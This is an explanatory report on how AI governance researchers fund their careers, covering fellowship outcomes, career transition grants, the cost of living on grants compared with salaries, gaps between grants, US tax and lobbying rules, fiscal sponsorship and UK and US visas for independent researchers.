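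Horizon lets people keep their jobs the longest. Training is remote and part-time from January to March, and fellows look for a host in April and May. They usually start in the summer, once a host has made them an offer, and Horizon says it finds a match for nearly everyone. The drawback is that someone who applied in August 2026 won't receive a salary from Horizon until about the middle of 2027.

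Horizon also runs a part-time, remote Career Accelerator that offers mentoring, career grants of up to $100,000 and help with job applications. Its second cohort had 45 participants. The Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Program Director (Career Accelerator)* sets a goal of 100 to 150 participants a year and more than $1 million in grants. A million dollars would pay for only ten grants of the maximum size, so most participants will get a small grant or none.

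### Where fellows go next

Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go?* is the broadest attempt to follow fellows from several programmes. Clay chose nine programmes that he thought could lead straight to a job, went through the profiles of 647 current and former fellows by hand, and recorded which other fellowships they had done. He found that 12.4% had done another fellowship before and 11.1% did one afterwards.

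| Programme | People | Another fellowship before | Another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| IAPS | 12 | 33.3% | 0% |
| All nine | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay was surprised that so many people took another fellowship after one that should have led to a job. A commenter replied that this seemed fine. If a fellowship pays for a career change and provides a mentor, some people will need three months and others six, and some won't change career at all.

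The pattern at ERA partly supports the reply. ERA's fellows were twice as likely to do another fellowship afterwards as to have done one before, and the reverse was true for MATS, as one would expect if people use ERA as a first step and MATS as a later one. In governance, the strongest link was between ERA and GovAI, where 13 people went directly from one to the other. For example, according to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, Claire Dennis was an ERA fellow in 2023, later became a Research Scholar at GovAI, and now works on AI governance at Microsoft.

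But the same figures would appear if fellows were looking for jobs and not finding them. Their profiles don't show what they applied for and were refused, which one would need to know to tell the two explanations apart. Repeat fellowships also leave fewer places for people who have never had one. At least five of the 28 IAPS fellows in 2026 had already held a research fellowship elsewhere in the field.

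The true share who go on to another fellowship is probably higher than 11.1%. Clay included people who were still on their fellowship and so could not yet have done another, and people may leave a short programme off their profile. Some of the groups are also small. The 20.2% at ERA represents 17 people, and the figure for the other programmes is about 10%.

Clay also estimated that 80% of the alumni now work in AI safety, mostly at nonprofits. He made this estimate quickly, using AI tools and his own judgement of what counted, without a formal definition. He estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, work at leading AI companies outside the safety teams. Nearly half the people in the data came from mainly technical programmes such as MATS, so the 80% may not hold for governance.

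Talos Network has the clearest figure for governance fellows alone. It reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles that contribute directly to AI policy and safety. Horizon reports that over 90% of its alumni went on to full-time jobs in policy and government, but the two rates are hard to compare. Horizon's includes people who work on biotechnology and other subjects, and its fellows spend six months or more inside an office that might hire them, a chance many Talos fellows don't get. In *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, Conrad counted 17 think tank placements for a programme with 40 to 50 fellows a year. He asked for $18,000 for each extra placement and raised nothing on that page.

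Hardly any of the jobs the programmes list are for people who work alone. IAPS names think tanks such as RAND and the Institute for Progress, and almost all of the 27 alumni ERA lists work at think tanks, research groups, universities or government institutes. Someone who hopes to continue doing independent research on grants can use a fellowship to build a track record, but most of the other fellows will be preparing for salaried work.

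It is also unclear how many of the alumni would have got such jobs without a fellowship. A programme that accepts one application in 200 picks people who were likely to do well anyway. A reader of the Talos appeal also questioned whether its fellows do more to reduce the risks of AI than the people employers would otherwise have hired. GovAI could test the first question fairly easily because it scores a work test for every serious candidate. It could compare where people who narrowly got a place and people who narrowly missed one are working a few years later.

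## What a researcher needs before leaving a job

Someone who resigns from a permanent job for a three-month stipend takes a large risk. Career transition grants, which pay living costs while a person moves into the field, can last longer, but they are still temporary, and their conditions rule out some ways of combining research with a job. Before resigning, a researcher has to work out how much funding to ask for and how long the next grant might take to arrive.

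### Grants for a change of career

BlueDot Impact now runs the main programme of this kind. Its *Career Transition Grants* reports 84 grants totalling $5.3 million, an average of about $63,000. The grants range from $20,000 to $200,000 and cover biosecurity as well as AI safety. An average grant would last just over a year at $5,000 a month, nine months at the $7,000 a month that GovAI pays its fellows in Washington, and less than six months at a professional salary of $140,000 a year.

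Policy work qualifies for BlueDot funding, and applicants don't need a conventional background in AI safety. They do need to show that they have already started, for instance by writing, organising or doing research. Strong work in a related field can also count, but someone whose job has nothing to do with AI or policy will probably have to do some unpaid work in the evenings before BlueDot will fund them.

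BlueDot's application form takes about 45 minutes. BlueDot may then ask a follow-up question, contact a referee or hold an interview. Manifund puts the average decision time at 12 days. Grantees send weekly updates and have regular calls with BlueDot to decide whether to continue, change or narrow the plan.

Coefficient Giving ran a similar programme until September 2026, when it handed the programme to BlueDot. Under the old terms, set out in Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding*, the programme paid for independent study, unpaid internships, career exploration, and degrees in subjects such as law and public policy. Coefficient Giving aimed to answer applicants within six weeks.

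BlueDot generally doesn't fund master's degrees or doctorates, because it thinks most people have a more direct route into the field. It makes exceptions, but this policy is a loss for governance, where some jobs require a law degree.

Halcyon Futures, which helps start new organisations in AI safety and related fields, offers larger transition grants of up to $500,000. Manifund reports that it has supported 200 career transitions. Researchers can apply only by email, so it probably suits people who already have a contact there.

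### How the conditions affect part-time work

| | BlueDot, now | Coefficient Giving, until September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does the applicant have to need the money? | No, but it must improve the transition | Yes |
| Part-time job during the grant | Not allowed | Allowed, and the grant lasted longer |
| Full-time job during the grant | Return the remaining money | Return a share for the time left |
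| Degrees | Rarely | Yes |

BlueDot bans other work during a Career Transition Grant, which pushes people to resign. Suppose a lawyer earns $150,000 and her firm would let her work half-time for half pay. She could live on $105,000, so she would need $30,000 to spend the other half of her time on AI governance for a year. BlueDot would not give her that grant while she kept her job, but it might give her $105,000 if she left. She would then do twice as much research for three and a half times the money, and have no job at the end. If she stays, the obvious alternative is a Rapid Grant, which has a limit of $20,000.

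People who work on a project every day find out sooner whether they are suited to it, and research done in spare hours is easily put aside for a paying client. These are good reasons to want full-time commitment, but asking for it limits BlueDot to people who can afford to resign, and they are a different group from the people who would do the best research.

Coefficient Giving's rules were much more neutral. Under the *Educational Scholarship Guidelines*, which it issued as Open Philanthropy, a grantee who found other paid work would by default get an extra week to finish for every 40 hours of that work, with no extra money. In effect, the grant paid for a fixed number of hours, which the grantee could spread out. In the guidelines' example, a person has $30,000 for six months of full-time study and takes a 20-hour-a-week job for the last two. They can finish the study a month late and keep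 all the money, or finish on time and return $5,000.

A paid fellowship also paused the grant, for up to six months in total. A grantee who got a three-month place at GovAI could take it and live on the rest of the grant afterwards, which would have covered the unpaid weeks between fellowships.

Coefficient Giving looked for applicants who could not otherwise find enough money, or whose other funding came with serious restrictions, so it could turn down a promising person who had equivalent support. A lawyer with half a salary and some savings might have seemed less in need than a recent graduate, even though the grant would have changed what both of them did. BlueDot asks only what the money would change, such as how soon the person could start or how ambitious the work could be.

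Neither programme lets people build up a reserve. Both ask for money back from a grantee who takes a full-time job. Under Open Philanthropy's rules, a grantee who did so four months into a six-month, $30,000 grant would normally return $10,000. This is fair to the next applicant, but someone whose new job falls through after a month has no grant to go back to. Grantees also had to return money for any period in which another funder was paying for the same thing, unless that funder meant to top up the grant.

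### Cecil Abungu's route into governance

Cecil Abungu worked on constitutional law before he moved into AI governance with two grants from Coefficient Giving. The first, in early 2020, paid for a year of research. He spent six months with what is now the Institute for Law & AI and six with a team at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He read widely, attended research seminars and presented his own work at them.

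In late 2021, a second grant supported his doctorate on law and AI at Cambridge. While studying, he also worked at the Initiative for Longtermism in Africa, which Coefficient Giving also funds and which trains people for AI governance research. He told Coefficient Giving that without the grant he would probably have had to take other work to pay for his studies.

Abungu spent his first year inside two organisations that could give him feedback and introduce him to people. The grant replaced his income, and his hosts provided much of the other support a job would have given him. Someone who uses the same money to work alone at home has to find that support elsewhere.

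His second grant would be hard to get today, because BlueDot would have to make an exception for a doctorate and his work at the initiative might break its rule against part-time roles. Robi Rahman's grant would also be hard to get. It funded four months of part-time study and internships while he finished a master's degree in data science. During that time he helped research and write Stanford's 2023 AI Index Report. He now works on the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Coefficient Giving chose both men as examples of success, so their stories don't show how grantees usually fare.

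### What the grant has to pay for

A salaried employee rarely sees everything an employer pays for. Wise (2022), in *Things for grant applicants to remember about living expenses*, lists costs that first-time applicants tend to forget:

- the employer's share of payroll taxes, which self-employed people often pay themselves
- health insurance, in countries without a national system
- repayments on student loans
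- unplanned costs such as medical bills and car repairs
- a laptop, a desk and travel for the project
- insurance against being unable to work

Wise explains that a short-term disability policy can replace income for about one to six months after an illness, an operation or a birth, but most policies don't cover pregnancy leave during their first 9 or 12 months. Someone who expects to have a child while living on a grant may therefore need to buy the policy before leaving their job.

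Suppose an American employer offers a salary of S. The employer also pays payroll tax of 7.65%, puts 10% into a pension (as GovAI does for its research scholars), and spends perhaps $7,000 on health insurance, $1,000 on disability insurance and $3,000 on equipment and travel. A grant that leaves the researcher equally well off would be about

G = S × (1 + 0.0765 + 0.10) + $11,000

A grant would have to be about $105,000 to match a salary of $80,000, and an $80,000 grant is worth about as much as a $59,000 salary. The insurance and equipment costs are illustrative, and the formula leaves out several details of the tax system, but the gap is large under any reasonable assumptions. It is smaller in countries where the state pays for health care.

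Grant recipients reached similar conclusions in *Grantees, how do you structure your finances and career?*, an online discussion about living on grants. One American researcher found a grant considerably worse than a salary of the same size, even before counting benefits, and said a tax deduction for the self-employed didn't come close to making up the difference. Another commenter guessed that a $50,000 salary costs an employer $75,000 to $100,000. He said he would prefer a grant of that larger amount to the salary, since he could skip benefits he didn't need, such as life insurance.

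The Long-Term Future Fund's rule of offering about 70% of industry pay looks less generous after this comparison. If the rule meant 70% of the salary alone, someone who could earn $100,000 would get $70,000, which by the formula above is worth about as much as a $50,000 salary. In the comments on Bergal and colleagues' list of grants, one reader asked why the fund didn't match academic pay instead. Another answered that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and tenure, while the fund could offer only money.

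Tax also depends on how a country classifies the grant. In the online discussion, a grantee in Brazil said a tax lawyer had found his research grant exempt from income tax. Another participant said Sweden has a similar exemption for grants paid as a lump sum. A third read Australia's rules to mean that a full-time university student might pay no tax on a scholarship, while someone studying independently would pay tax on a grant. BlueDot calls its money a fellowship grant, not a salary or payment for services, and leaves grantees to get their own tax advice.

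The timing of payments can matter as much as the rate. One American received 26 months of pay in one calendar year. Paying tax on all of it that year would have hurt him badly financially, but he used an accounting method that counts income in the period when it is earned.

In the United States, employees who lose their jobs can usually claim unemployment insurance, but independent contractors can't. A researcher whose grant ends therefore needs savings to cover the few months when an employee might receive benefits. Funders may be willing to help, but applicants have to ask. A person who had received three grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund, another part of EA Funds, thought its managers would happily pay 10–20% more if the extra money made someone more productive or a project more sustainable.

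### How long the gaps between grants last

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much of the time a grant-funded researcher has an income. Suppose that each grant lasts g months, a decision takes L months, and each application succeeds with probability p. The researcher applies only after the money runs out, and sends the next application as soon as a rejection arrives. On average it takes 1/p applications to get a grant, so

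unpaid wait = L/p

share of time paid = g / (g + L/p)

The Long-Term Future Fund's figures to April 2023 show a median wait of 29 days and a success rate of 37%. At those rates, the unpaid wait for a six-month grant is about 2.5 months, and the researcher has an income 70% of the time. If a decision takes three months and only 10% of applications succeed, the wait is 30 months and the researcher has an income 17% of the time. A 10% success rate is not especially pessimistic, since Grantmaking.ai funded 5.7% of its applicants, and the first round of the Corrigibility Research Fund, a small technical programme, funded eight of more than 100.

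Few researchers would wait 30 months without pay. Most would go back to ordinary work and do research in the evenings or not at all. Because funders are slow and the odds are poor, a researcher who applies to one funder at a time will spend most of their career in other work.

Even the 70% is optimistic because it uses the median decision time, while the average wait depends on the mean. With the Long-Term Future Fund's mean of 54 days, the wait grows to 4.7 months and the share falls to 56%. One applicant commented on the fund's 2023 list that they had emailed twice in four months without a reply. A manager apologised and said they had missed the emails.

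Longer grants substantially increase the share of time a researcher has an income. With the fund's median figures, that share is 82% for 12-month grants and 70% for six-month grants. If decisions take three months and 10% of applications succeed, extending grants from six months to 12 raises it from 17% to 29%.

The average wait is also a poor guide to how much someone should save. With a 37% success rate, a researcher would need to apply five times to have a 90% chance of at least one grant. At 29 days per application, that takes nearly five months, about twice the average wait. A researcher who spends $5,000 a month would need about $24,000 in savings to cover that time.

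### Applying early and to several funders

A researcher can shorten the gap by applying while the old grant is still running. If there is time for k decisions before the money ends, the researcher enters the gap only if all k fail, so the average wait becomes

(1 − p)^k × L/p

Applying to n funders at once also helps. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one says yes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

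and P replaces p in the other formulas. The table gives results for six-month grants, assuming that a new grant starts when the old one ends.

| When and how the researcher applies | 29-day decisions, 37% success | 3-month decisions, 10% success |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time, after the money ends | 2.5 months unpaid (70% paid) | 30 months (17%) |
| One at a time, from 3 months before the end | 0.6 months (91%) | 27 months (18%) |
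| One at a time, from the first day of the grant | 0.2 months (98%) | 24 months (20%) |
| Five at once, after the money ends | 1.1 months (85%) | 7.3 months (45%) |
| Five at once, from 3 months before the end | almost none | 4.3 months (58%) |
| Five at once, from the first day of the grant | almost none | 2.6 months (70%) |

Applying three months early nearly closes the funding gap if the funder decides quickly and accepts a third of applicants. It makes hardly any difference when funders are slow and accept few applicants, because there is time for only one decision. A researcher who depends on such funders needs several applications under way from the day the current grant begins.

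Two batches of five grant applications at 25 hours each would take 250 hours, almost a quarter of a six-month grant. The actual total should be lower, since many funders reject people after a short form, and BlueDot's form takes less than an hour. But a researcher who applies from the first day of a grant also has no results from it to show.

Current decision times are mostly good, ranging from an average of 12 days at BlueDot to a stated six to eight weeks at the Transformative AI Fund. These funds have not published their success rates, so applicants can't put their own numbers into the model. If BlueDot accepted 10% of proposals, a person who kept reapplying would wait about four months on average, but few people could send a new and equally good proposal every two weeks.

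### Why one rejection makes another more likely

The table's figures are based on each application being independent, but real decisions are linked because the applicant, and often the plan, is the same each time. For example, a weak work sample hurts the applicant's chances with every funder that reads it.

Suppose that half of all applicants have a 20% chance with every funder, and the other half have no chance at all. The average success rate is still 10%. But a random applicant who approaches five funders at once now has a 34% chance of at least one grant, instead of 41%. And if all five reject them, the probability that they belong to the stronger half falls to

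0.8^5 / (0.8^5 + 1) = 25%

so their next application has only a 5% chance. People who start out with average odds should become more pessimistic with each rejection, and think about changing the plan before sending it again.

Funders are also not fully independent of one another. Some share applications, and some people, such as Lowe Lundin, help make decisions at more than one funder. Changes in donations can also affect everyone who applies in the same months. When the Long-Term Future Fund put grants on hold in 2023, a second application to the fund that summer would have faced the same shortage as the first.

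The link between funding decisions helps people who succeed. In the discussion among grantees, one participant argued that getting a grant one year is strong evidence that a person can get another the next, because they have gained experience and contacts. Another replied that this is less true of first grants, because a funder may find it worth paying to try someone with only a 20% chance of being excellent. Most people funded on that basis should expect their grants not to be renewed. The second view seems more realistic for a newcomer with a three- or six-month grant, while a researcher with several years of published work can rely more on the first.

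### Who stays part-time and who leaves

The best evidence on money as a barrier in governance comes from a small survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, 17 of whom worked in AI safety and 20 of whom wanted to. They rated 15 barriers from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Among the 13 people in governance and policy, financial limitations, such as having to take unpaid time off to learn, averaged 2.92, close to "moderately", and were the third-largest barrier. Among the 21 people in technical work, they averaged 1.90 and ranked twelfth.

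With so few people, the difference may be partly luck. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.5, a gap this large would appear roughly one time in twenty even if there were no underlying difference between the two groups. But the gap is plausibly real, since technical researchers have more funders to apply to and may have saved more from well-paid jobs.

Governance respondents rated the lack of well-paid local jobs (3.46) and confusion about how much they needed to learn (3.08) as bigger barriers than their finances. The first is also about money, but a grant would solve it only temporarily. The survey can't show how many people had already given up, because it reached only those still interested.

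An older survey suggests that people with more to lose worry more about funding. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that, in answers the nonprofit AI Safety Support collected in early 2021, people in industry were more concerned about funding than academics were. The author found this surprising, but someone leaving an engineering job gives up a large salary, while many academics can change topic and keep their post. Someone involved in the survey estimated that half the respondents came from the audience of one YouTube presenter, Rob Miles, so they may not have been typical.

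The same analysis covers 61 participants in an introductory AI safety course. Only two said they would look for funding next, and most planned to look for a job, internship or fellowship. Even among people who want to enter the field, few seem to want to live on a grant.

In MATS's 2025 survey of its mostly technical alumni, about 18 of 20 respondents from the oldest three cohorts covered had received funding since the programme, compared with about 7 of 33 from the newest two. The newer alumni had had much less time to apply, and many already had jobs, so the difference doesn't show that grants have become harder to get.

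Nobody seems to have measured how many governance researchers stay part-time, or leave the field, because they can't get funding. A commenter on *Mental health challenges in the AI safety ecosystem* (2026) looked for a census of AI safety workers that separates stable jobs from fellowships, grants and unemployment, and couldn't find one. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours has collected relevant data since 2024 but, as far as the commenter could tell, has not published totals by type of employment.

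The commenter did find figures for one group of 18 MATS fellows, five months after an extension of their fellowship. About six were doing independent research, four were taking doctorates, three worked at established organisations and three were unemployed. MATS said the unemployment was partly because there were more researchers than posts. This small, mostly technical group can't represent governance researchers, but it shows that people who get through a very selective programme can still end up without an income.

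The post describes a survey in which 45% of people working on AI safety had considered cutting back or leaving. The question was about psychological difficulties such as burnout and trouble switching off from work, so the 45% doesn't measure money problems. Insecure funding may contribute to the strain, but the published results don't separate it from other causes.

Follow-up studies of fellows also tend to miss those who leave. The dataset behind *Where do AI safety fellows go?* includes only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, an estimated third to half of all alumni. A reader pointed out that MATS claims 446 alumni while the dataset has 218, and suspected that many of the missing people no longer work on AI safety. If so, the estimate that 80% of alumni have stayed in the field is too high. The same reader wondered how many people take a second fellowship mainly for the money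 and would have preferred a grant, which can't be determined from the dataset.

In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), rmoehn describes four years of trying to become a technical researcher from southern Japan. For much of that time, rmoehn worked part-time to pay for the research. The researcher Paul Christiano then funded nine months of work between January 2019 and January 2020. rmoehn settled on $5,000 a month, which had to cover social insurance, time spent on accounts and taxes, and savings for periods without a grant.

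When the money ran out, rmoehn applied to two funds, including the Long-Term Future Fund, and both rejected the applications. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, had accepted rmoehn's project for that spring, but rmoehn had no money to live on during it. rmoehn could have gone back to a part-time job and tried again, but decided to look for work in software.

rmoehn didn't blame the funders. The results so far had not been good enough to persuade Christiano to continue, and living far from other researchers had made it hard to build relationships with people who might have vouched for the work. rmoehn thought the biggest mistake had been to aim for results and a job from the start, instead of spending the first two years learning the basics of machine learning. More money would have bought time to fix this, but a funder comparing rmoehn with other applicants had little reason to provide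 it.

Others took much less risk. The American researcher who found his grant worth less than a salary didn't resign until his first one-year grant was final, and each renewal came well before the old grant ran out. Another participant, who had two children, was afraid to give up full-time employment until he considered how often recruiters contacted him. He was more than 90% confident that he could find a job within a week or two of a grant ending. For people who are less sure, he suggested asking their employer for a sabbatical, so they would have a job to return to if the funding ended.

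## Legal status, country and visas

A researcher with savings, a good proposal and a willing funder can still have trouble getting paid. A charity must be able to show that it spent its money on charitable work. If it funds another charity, the recipient has the same duty and keeps accounts, but if it funds a person, the funder has to do more of the checking itself.

### Paying a person instead of an organisation

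American tax law affects researchers in many countries because so much of the money comes from American donors. The rules are strict for private foundations, which are charities that usually get their money from one person, family or company. Under section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code, a private foundation owes tax if it gives an individual a grant for travel, study or something similar, unless the grant meets certain conditions. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, explains them in *IRC Section 4945(g) Individual Grants*:

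- The foundation chooses recipients by objective and nondiscriminatory criteria, from a group large enough to make the programme charitable.
- The IRS has approved the foundation's procedure in advance.
- The grant is a scholarship, a prize, or money for a specific purpose, such as producing a report or improving the recipient's skills.

Most governance research counts as "producing a report". The foundation needs approval for its grant-making procedure, but not for each grant. It must also plan to collect reports from grantees, and the people who choose the grantees must not stand to benefit from the choice.

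A foundation that hears nothing from the IRS for 45 days can treat its procedure as approved, but this is risky for grantees who hope for a renewal. In one case the IRS objected after the 45 days. The foundation could finish paying the grants it had already awarded without owing tax, but renewals were taxable. The first penalty for a taxable grant is 20% of the amount ($14,000 on a $70,000 grant), plus 5% ($3,500) from any manager who knowingly agreed to it, according to Family Foundation Advisor's *Think Before Speaking* (2016).

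Many donors give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which they recommend grants. The statute, as reproduced by OpenJurist, taxes any payment from such a fund to an individual, so the money has to go through an organisation.

A private foundation can avoid the rules on grants to individuals by funding an organisation that pays individuals. The IRS doesn't count this as a grant to an individual if the foundation names no recipient and the organisation chooses recipients independently. A foundation can therefore pay for a fellowship programme without vetting the fellows, but it can't use this route to support a person it has picked.

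The law probably explains little of why a large funder would prefer institutions if it already has a procedure for funding individuals. Coefficient Giving typically pays individuals faster than universities.

The burden is heavier for a small fund that makes many unusual grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers cited legal risk as one reason for closing it. Most of its grants caused its host charity little difficulty, but many grants to individuals, to companies or for work close to advocacy took disproportionate time, and one manager gradually began to consider only grants the charity could handle. An applicant rejected for that reason might never find out. The Transformative AI Fund can still make such grants, and its host is working to simplify its procedures.

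American foundations also have to check the organisations they fund abroad. According to the IRS, a foundation can avoid the tax if the recipient already has American charitable status, or if a qualified tax adviser, such as a lawyer or accountant, confirms in writing that the recipient is equivalent to an American public charity. The foundation can generally rely on that advice for two tax periods.

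Otherwise, the foundation must take on "expenditure responsibility", which the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes. Before making the grant, the foundation looks into the organisation's history and managers. The organisation agrees in writing to report every year, make its books available, repay money it doesn't use for the agreed purpose, and spend none of the grant on lobbying. The foundation then reports the grant to the IRS. In one case, a foundation left a grant off its annual return, and the grant was taxable even though the foundation corrected the mistake after the deadline.

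These checks apply to organisations, while grants to individuals have their own rules. A foundation with an approved procedure for such grants might therefore find it easier to pay a researcher in Nairobi directly than to fund a new institute there.

### Limits on lobbying

Governance researchers often recommend changes to the law, so they need to know when that counts as lobbying. Private foundations pay tax on money they spend on lobbying, but the IRS makes an exception for nonpartisan analysis, study and research.

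Such research can take a side. In one IRS example, a foundation publishes a report on the costs and benefits of using pesticides and of doing without them, and concludes that legislators should act promptly. This isn't lobbying, because readers have enough information to form their own opinion. In another, a foundation is lobbying when it collects evidence of the dangers of pesticides and supports bills to ban them without setting out the facts fully and fairly.

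By the same reasoning, a foundation could pay for a study that recommends licensing AI developers if the study also presents the case against licensing fairly. Spending on a briefing that listed only the benefits of a pending licensing bill would probably be taxable. The foundation also can't limit the study's distribution to people interested in only one side.

Two more exceptions help policy researchers. If a government body asks for technical advice, the answer can include opinions on the matter it asked about, according to the IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures*. Foundations can also pay for discussion of broad social and economic problems, even with legislators, as long as the discussion doesn't address the merits of a specific bill, according to the IRS's *Taxable expenditures*.

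Public charities, which generally have many donors, can do some lobbying. By default they must keep it from becoming a "substantial part" of their work, and the IRS judges this from all the circumstances, including volunteers' time. They can instead choose a fixed spending limit. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the formula, which produces these limits:

| Charity's yearly spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending |
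|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% |
| $1 million | $175,000 | 17.5% |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% |

A charity's yearly limit on lobbying spending never exceeds $1 million. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a tax of 25% of the excess, and one that lobbies too much over four years can lose its tax exemption. A small policy institute could easily spend one day a week on legislation under these rules. Fear of breaking the rules may restrict researchers more than the rules themselves, since grantmakers may not want to judge how balanced a paper will be.

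### How a fiscal sponsor works

Under Model A, the most comprehensive form of fiscal sponsorship, the researcher's project legally becomes part of the charity that receives the grant.

Convergence Analysis, an American nonprofit, sponsors AI governance work and describes the process in *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. The researcher sends a short description of the project, its funding and its timetable, and then has an introductory call. Convergence answers within two weeks of the call. If it accepts the project, it receives the grants, pays the staff, keeps the books and files the tax returns. The researcher does the research, raises the money and manages any team.

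Ashgro, another American sponsor, focuses on AI safety and hires the project leader as an employee. According to its *FAQs*, a good candidate might be either a technical researcher who has won a grant or a new five-person organisation that studies AI policy. Ashgro works with projects in most countries.

A third sponsor, Rethink Priorities, sponsored or incubated seven projects in 2024, including Epoch AI and Apollo Research. Impala's profile of the group, *Rethink Priorities*, reports 71 expressions of interest and 12 supported projects since July 2022. Most groups that ask probably don't get support, especially since Rethink Priorities started some of the 12 projects itself.

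Convergence charges about 7% of what a project spends, and Ashgro usually charges 5–10% of what it receives. *How to accelerate your new EA organization*, a guide by an employee of Rethink Priorities, gives 6–10% as common. On a $100,000 grant, a 7% fee leaves about $93,000 for salary, employer's taxes, benefits and equipment. With the illustrative American costs used earlier, that pays for a salary of about $70,000, compared with $76,000 without the fee.

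A sponsor's fee is lower than the cost of running a charity for one person, but some sponsors won't take on a single researcher. Convergence requires spending of at least $100,000 a year, more than twice the average Long-Term Future Fund grant. It also wants applicants with strong funding prospects, so a researcher still needs to find a funder.

Sponsorship solves the funder's problem more completely than the researcher's. The funder can pay a charity, which takes responsibility for the money. The researcher goes on a payroll and, as an employee, may be able to claim unemployment insurance when the grant ends. But they still pay normal income tax, and the sponsor's lobbying limits apply to their work. Ashgro, for example, has to limit how much its projects support proposed legislation.

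Researchers also give up some control. The sponsor has the final say over the project's money, and its rules on hiring, travel and expenses can slow decisions. The sponsor can't simply pass a foundation's money on to a researcher the foundation has chosen, because the foundation may then still be making a grant to that individual. Some sponsors supervise projects much more closely than others, as Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) points out, so it is worth asking about this before signing.

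One reader of the Rethink Priorities employee's guide suggested that small American groups set up their own charity instead. Groups that expect $50,000 or less can apply with a short IRS form. The process might take a few months, but there is no sponsor's fee. This could suit two or three people with a lasting project, but it is a lot of administration for one person with a six-month grant.

### Visas for people without an employer

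A researcher who can work in their own country doesn't need a visa to live on a grant. Moving to London or Washington, where many of the jobs and contacts are, is harder because most work visas depend on an employer.

Britain has two visas that allow self-employment without a job offer. The Global Talent visa is for leaders and potential leaders in a field, and the High Potential Individual (HPI) visa is for recent graduates of highly ranked foreign universities. The terms in the table come from two British government pages, *Work in the UK as a researcher or academic leader* and *High Potential Individual (HPI) visa*. The costs include the application fee, the health surcharge and, for the HPI visa, a £252 check of the applicant's degree.

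| | Global Talent | High Potential Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Endorsement by an expert body | Degree from an eligible university in the last 5 years |
| Length | Up to 5 years, renewable | 2 years, or 3 with a doctorate, not renewable |
| Permanent settlement | Possible after 3 years | Time doesn't count |
| Cost for 2 years | £2,836 | £3,202 |

The Global Talent visa has no minimum salary, so a modest grant doesn't in itself disqualify an applicant. But UKRI, the main British public research funder, explains in *Getting a Global Talent visa to do research in the UK* that it offers fast endorsement to people on research grants only if it has approved both the funder and the British organisation that employs or hosts them. Someone working alone at home therefore can't use this route, even if UKRI has approved their funder.

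The realistic option for that person is peer review, which requires a CV and a letter of recommendation but no job offer. The British Academy reviews applicants in the humanities and social sciences. Peer review usually takes five weeks, and the visa decision takes another three for people outside Britain. That wait is manageable, and the harder part is probably convincing reviewers that a newcomer with one fellowship and no publications is a potential leader.

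The HPI visa suits newcomers better, but only if they graduated from a university on the government's list. The government bases this list on world rankings, so a graduate of an unranked university in Ghana or Peru can't get the visa however good their research is. Applicants usually also need £1,270 in savings, and there is a yearly limit on applications.

Whether GovAI can sponsor a visa depends on the post. It can sponsor three-month visas for its London fellows, according to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track*, though they have to stay in the country where they applied for part of the wait. It can't sponsor anyone for its one-year Entrepreneur-in-Residence post, because that person is building their own organisation, but it offers to help candidates look into the Global Talent and HPI visas. A foreigner may therefore find it easier to come to London for a three-month fellowship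 than to stay and start an organisation.

The United States has fewer options for people who work alone. The O-1A visa, for people with outstanding achievements, has no yearly limit or lottery, but applicants need an employer to sponsor them, according to the Institute for Progress. The regulation, reproduced in NAFSA's *8 CFR 214.2(o)*, also lets an American agent file the petition but doesn't let researchers file their own.

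Independent researchers can apply for two kinds of US green card, which gives permanent residence, without a job offer. One is for the small percentage of people at the very top of their field, according to the Illinois Institute of Technology. The other is for people with advanced degrees who persuade the government that waiving the job offer requirement is in the national interest. The US Department of Justice published a decision that changed the test for this waiver, in the case of an aerospace researcher who had applied without an employer. Both routes require a lot of evidence for someone who only wants to spend a year on a grant.

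A fiscal sponsor might help here, because it can employ a researcher who has no employer. Rethink Priorities had made 20 visa applications in Britain and the United States by the time of Impala's profile. An established team can probably get such help more easily than one person with a short grant.

### Where grants can't go

A funder may be unable to pay researchers who stay in their home country. BlueDot Impact can't pay anyone in 23 countries and territories, including India, China, Russia, Iran, Venezuela and ten African countries. India and China together have about a third of the world's people. The restriction depends on where the money goes, not on the recipient's nationality, so an Indian researcher living in London could apply. BlueDot doesn't give a reason for each country.

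Coefficient Giving warned applicants to its governance call that national rules on receiving foreign money might delay a grant. It also did extra checks on organisations without US charitable status. Winners of the same open call may therefore be paid at different speeds.

Location also affects how long a grant lasts. The table shows how many months of salary $100,000 would cover in London and in Washington, based on GovAI's pay ranges for its Entrepreneur-in-Residence post. It assumes $1.30 to the pound and ignores the employer's other costs.

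| Point in GovAI's pay range | London | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 13.2 months (£70,000 a year) | 15 months ($80,000) |
| Middle | 10.1 months (£91,750) | 9.2 months ($130,000) |
| Highest | 8.1 months (£113,500) | 6.7 months ($180,000) |

The grant lasts longer in Washington for the lowest-paid person and longer in London for the other two. These figures are based on one employer's salaries, not on the cost of living in each city. A researcher somewhere much cheaper could live on $100,000 for years, but a funder might not offer that much. The Long-Term Future Fund, for instance, based its grants on local industry pay.

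Lower pay makes research in poorer countries cheaper for funders, but it doesn't reduce the cost of legal checks. If the checks cost $3,000, they would add 3% to a $100,000 grant and 15% to a $20,000 grant.

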